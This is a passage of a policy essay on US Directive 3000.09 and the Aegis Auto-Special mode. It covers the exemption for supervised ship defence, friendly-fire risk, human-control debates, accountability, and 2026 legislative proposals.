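The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version dates from January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, reproduced the current version with comments in *NOTEWORTHY*.

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It classes a weapon as autonomous if the weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, and as semi-autonomous if a person selects the targets. Aegis is therefore semi-autonomous in Semi-Auto and Auto SM but autonomous in Auto-Special.

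An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before it enters service. A weapon that defends a crewed ship does not need this review if it meets three conditions:

- Operators supervise it.
- It selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence against an attempted time-critical or saturation attack.

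Using Auto-Special against a missile raid meets all three conditions. Using it against a single missile can also meet them if the missile leaves the crew too little time. A statement that triggers automatic fire on a slow, unknown aircraft 60 miles away is harder to justify, because the crew would have several minutes to identify it.

Limiting exempt weapons to equipment targets does not protect a friendly pilot. The directive bars these weapons from selecting people as targets, but not from firing on a vehicle with people inside, and Scharre lists aircraft among the objects they may target.

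An exempt weapon must still meet the rest of the directive. The department must test it realistically, its displays must give operators clear feedback on its status, and whoever authorises its use must follow the rules of engagement. The displays on USS Gettysburg, which sometimes showed out-of-date IFF replies, arguably fell short of the feedback requirement.

The weapon must also complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input. On an Aegis ship, the doctrine statements set most of those limits. But the directive's approval process applies to weapon systems, and a captain can write a new statement long after the system enters service. The process therefore does not check whether a particular altitude limit would prevent fire on a returning friendly fighter.

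The 2023 version is looser for ships without crews. Scharre points out that the Pentagon could put a supervised system such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without senior approval, and that the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks would not apply. The supervisor would be elsewhere and would rely on a communications link to stop a mistaken engagement.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the department applies these categories. Officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

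### The revision ordered in 2026

The 2023 directive remained in force through 2025. Congress then required notice of waivers of the directive, in a provision that AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records as enacted. This requirement probably has little effect on Auto-Special, because a weapon exempt from the senior review does not need a waiver of that review.

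On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum calls for systems that respect the chain of command and does not mention the exemption for crewed ships.

The vocabulary is part of the difficulty. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means and that the existing definitions need an update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

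The CSIS proposal is aimed at newer AI, but it would suit Aegis too. An identification statement that wrongly labels a jet hostile can be as dangerous as the firing statement that uses the label, and a review of only the firing step would miss that error.

### Other states and the United Nations talks

Allies that sail together do not use the same test of human control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three different formulas among Australia's coalition partners. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under it, a person can exercise control by supervising the system in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand.

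The second option nearly describes a doctrine statement. A British captain could therefore argue that well-chosen limits are a form of human control. The policy does not specify how narrow the limits must be or how long a captain may leave them active.

China has proposed banning only a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described unacceptable weapons as those that combine several features, including that nobody can stop them once they start. A ship's automatic weapons would fall outside that class if they had a fire inhibit switch and an abort button, however broad the ship's doctrine statements were.

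The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's working draft covers systems that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, which would include Auto-Special. It would regulate many such systems instead of banning them, by limiting the types of target and the area and duration of use. Captains already write similar limits into doctrine statements.

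In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. A treaty based on the draft would probably leave supervised ship defence lawful. It would do more to restrict statements that cover a wide area for days.

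### Does a statement carry the captain's decision?

The Navy argues that a captain who has approved, tested and activated a statement has already decided to fire. The captain has chosen what the computer may shoot at, where and for how long, much like a captain who tells a gun crew to fire on anything low and fast from the east. A decision made calmly with a review board may also be better than one made by a tired officer with seconds to act. The crew of USS Vincennes, for example, badly misjudged a single track under pressure.

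The best argument against counting the captain's authorisation as human control is that the captain has approved a description of a target without seeing the object that will match it. A gunner who recognises a friendly aircraft can hold fire despite the order, but the computer can do so only if somebody has written that exception into its rules.

This objection is stronger when conditions change. In the earlier calculation, the same statement matched 1 percent of friendly aircraft with IFF working and 20 percent after IFF failed. A captain who accepted the first risk has not knowingly accepted the second. Automatic fire under the statement reflects the captain's decision only while the assumptions behind the statement hold, or if the captain learns that they have failed and leaves the statement active anyway.

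The researchers Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts doubt that people keep meaningful control even when they are present. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they argue that decades of automation in air defence have made it seem normal for operators to play a smaller part in decisions to fire. As ARI summarises their argument, operators tend to approve what the machine proposes instead of deciding for themselves. For control to be meaningful, operators need to understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's output.

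Aegis crews can fail each of these tests. Montgomery found in interviews that some operators did not understand how doctrine statements interact. Gettysburg's crew thought every friendly aircraft had landed. A sailor with a few seconds and one screen has little chance to question how a contact is labelled. But a person probably decided to fire on the jets, so the argument behind these tests counts against manual approval as well as Auto-Special.

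A defender of the Navy can answer that Bode and Watts look for human control in the wrong place. The operator's smaller role may be a sensible division of labour if the captain and the review board understand the rule and the conditions in which it will operate. Accidents are also poor evidence of how often operators caught the machine's mistakes. This answer is fairly strong for a narrow rule that a captain activates during a raid, but much weaker for one that a review board wrote months earlier for different waters.

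CNA judges the whole process by its results, including how many friendly forces and civilians it harms. That process runs from intelligence and planning through identification to the shot. If automatic fire with good identification killed fewer friendly forces than manual fire and protected the ship equally well, CNA's argument would favour the automatic setting, because requiring a final button press could lead to more deaths.

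However, outsiders cannot measure the results before a war, because friendly fire is too rare and the Navy's data are too secret. A system with a low accident rate could also pass a purely outcome-based test even if nobody on board understood its rules. CNA's defenders could reply that near misses and simulated friendly tracks provide evidence before anyone is killed, but this answer is good only if navies collect the data and let somebody independent examine them.

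The three positions are closest on a statement that covers only low, fast tracks near the ship and stays active for a few minutes during an attack. They differ most on a broad statement that nobody has reviewed since the ship moved to different waters. With either kind of statement, requiring a person to press a button before firing adds control only if that person has evidence the statement doesn't take into account and time to use it.

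### When a statement fires as written on a friend

Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship is absolute, and delegating authority does not remove it. If an Auto-Special statement destroys a friendly jet, the captain therefore has to answer for the shot, even if the software worked perfectly and another officer activated the statement with written permission. The law of war adds little here, because its rules on choosing targets mainly protect civilians and people who are out of the fight, not a navy's own pilots.

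A captain can be answerable for a friendly-fire incident without being to blame for it. If the captain approved limits that plainly allowed the system to fire on returning fighters, most of the blame lies with the captain and the review board. If the limits were reasonable but a technician knew that IFF had failed and told nobody, the technician shares the blame. Commanders ashore may also share it if they sent the ship to sea with a known defect.

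These questions are easier to investigate with doctrine statements than with a learned model. ARI notes that older systems such as Aegis follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why an input led to an action. Investigators could find which condition the jet met and, if the ship kept good records, who wrote it.

A readable rule can still concentrate blame unfairly, because the captain's signature is easier to find than the people responsible for years of poor maintenance or a rushed training schedule. Even after Gettysburg, investigators put most of the blame on the captain's decision to shoot, although many people had contributed. After an automatic shot, there would be no decision at the moment of firing to examine, so investigators would have to look harder at who wrote the limits, who knew they no longer fitted, and who could have turned the key back to red.

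In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess the June memorandum, which places accountability for military AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This helps on a ship because the people answerable for a statement can also change it, but they may end up investigating themselves.

### Proposals for a legal minimum

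Several members of Congress tried in 2026 to put a requirement for human involvement into law. The main reason, according to an expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), is that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. A law is harder to change, though vague wording leaves the executive nearly as much freedom.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and return it to manual control. The draft is far from a ban, since the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology.

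Auto-Special would probably already meet most of these requirements, because an officer watches the engagement and the crew can stop it with the key or the abort button, or fight manually. The text would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, but the phrase has never been clearly defined, so a captain and a critic could still disagree about whether activating a doctrine statement is enough.

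Its requirements for records may matter more to friendly pilots. Weapons would have to keep the data and logic they used to select targets, and the department would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository covered Aegis and outsiders could see the results, they could begin to learn how often friendly tracks match active statements. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

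A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would bar the Pentagon from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Whether such a ban covered Auto-Special would depend on what "fully" means. In one common scheme, a weapon is fully autonomous if nobody can observe and correct it in time. A ship's missile fired at a target a few miles away may meet that description, even with an officer's hand on the key.

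The House draft was more limited. It would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports or influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The defence bill was still not law on 8 December, the date of the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

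In April, ARI made the most specific proposal, which would guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon used lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. The rule would also exempt time-critical defensive systems, and therefore most uses of Auto-Special. ARI bases the five-second minimum partly on a study of how quickly drivers take in a traffic scene, which is weak evidence about naval officers.

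The exclusion makes sense for the Phalanx gun, which has only a few seconds to stop a missile. It is less obviously necessary for longer-range missiles. In the earlier calculation, a crew facing four missiles at 600 metres a second had 25 seconds to decide. Spending five seconds on each missile would take 20 seconds, so the crew could still fire at all four.

The proposed five-second minimum is enough time to stop a shot that already looks wrong, but rarely enough to find out whose aircraft it is. ARI calls the window a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee. It also states that the Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired, because none of their checks in that minute identified the track as friendly.
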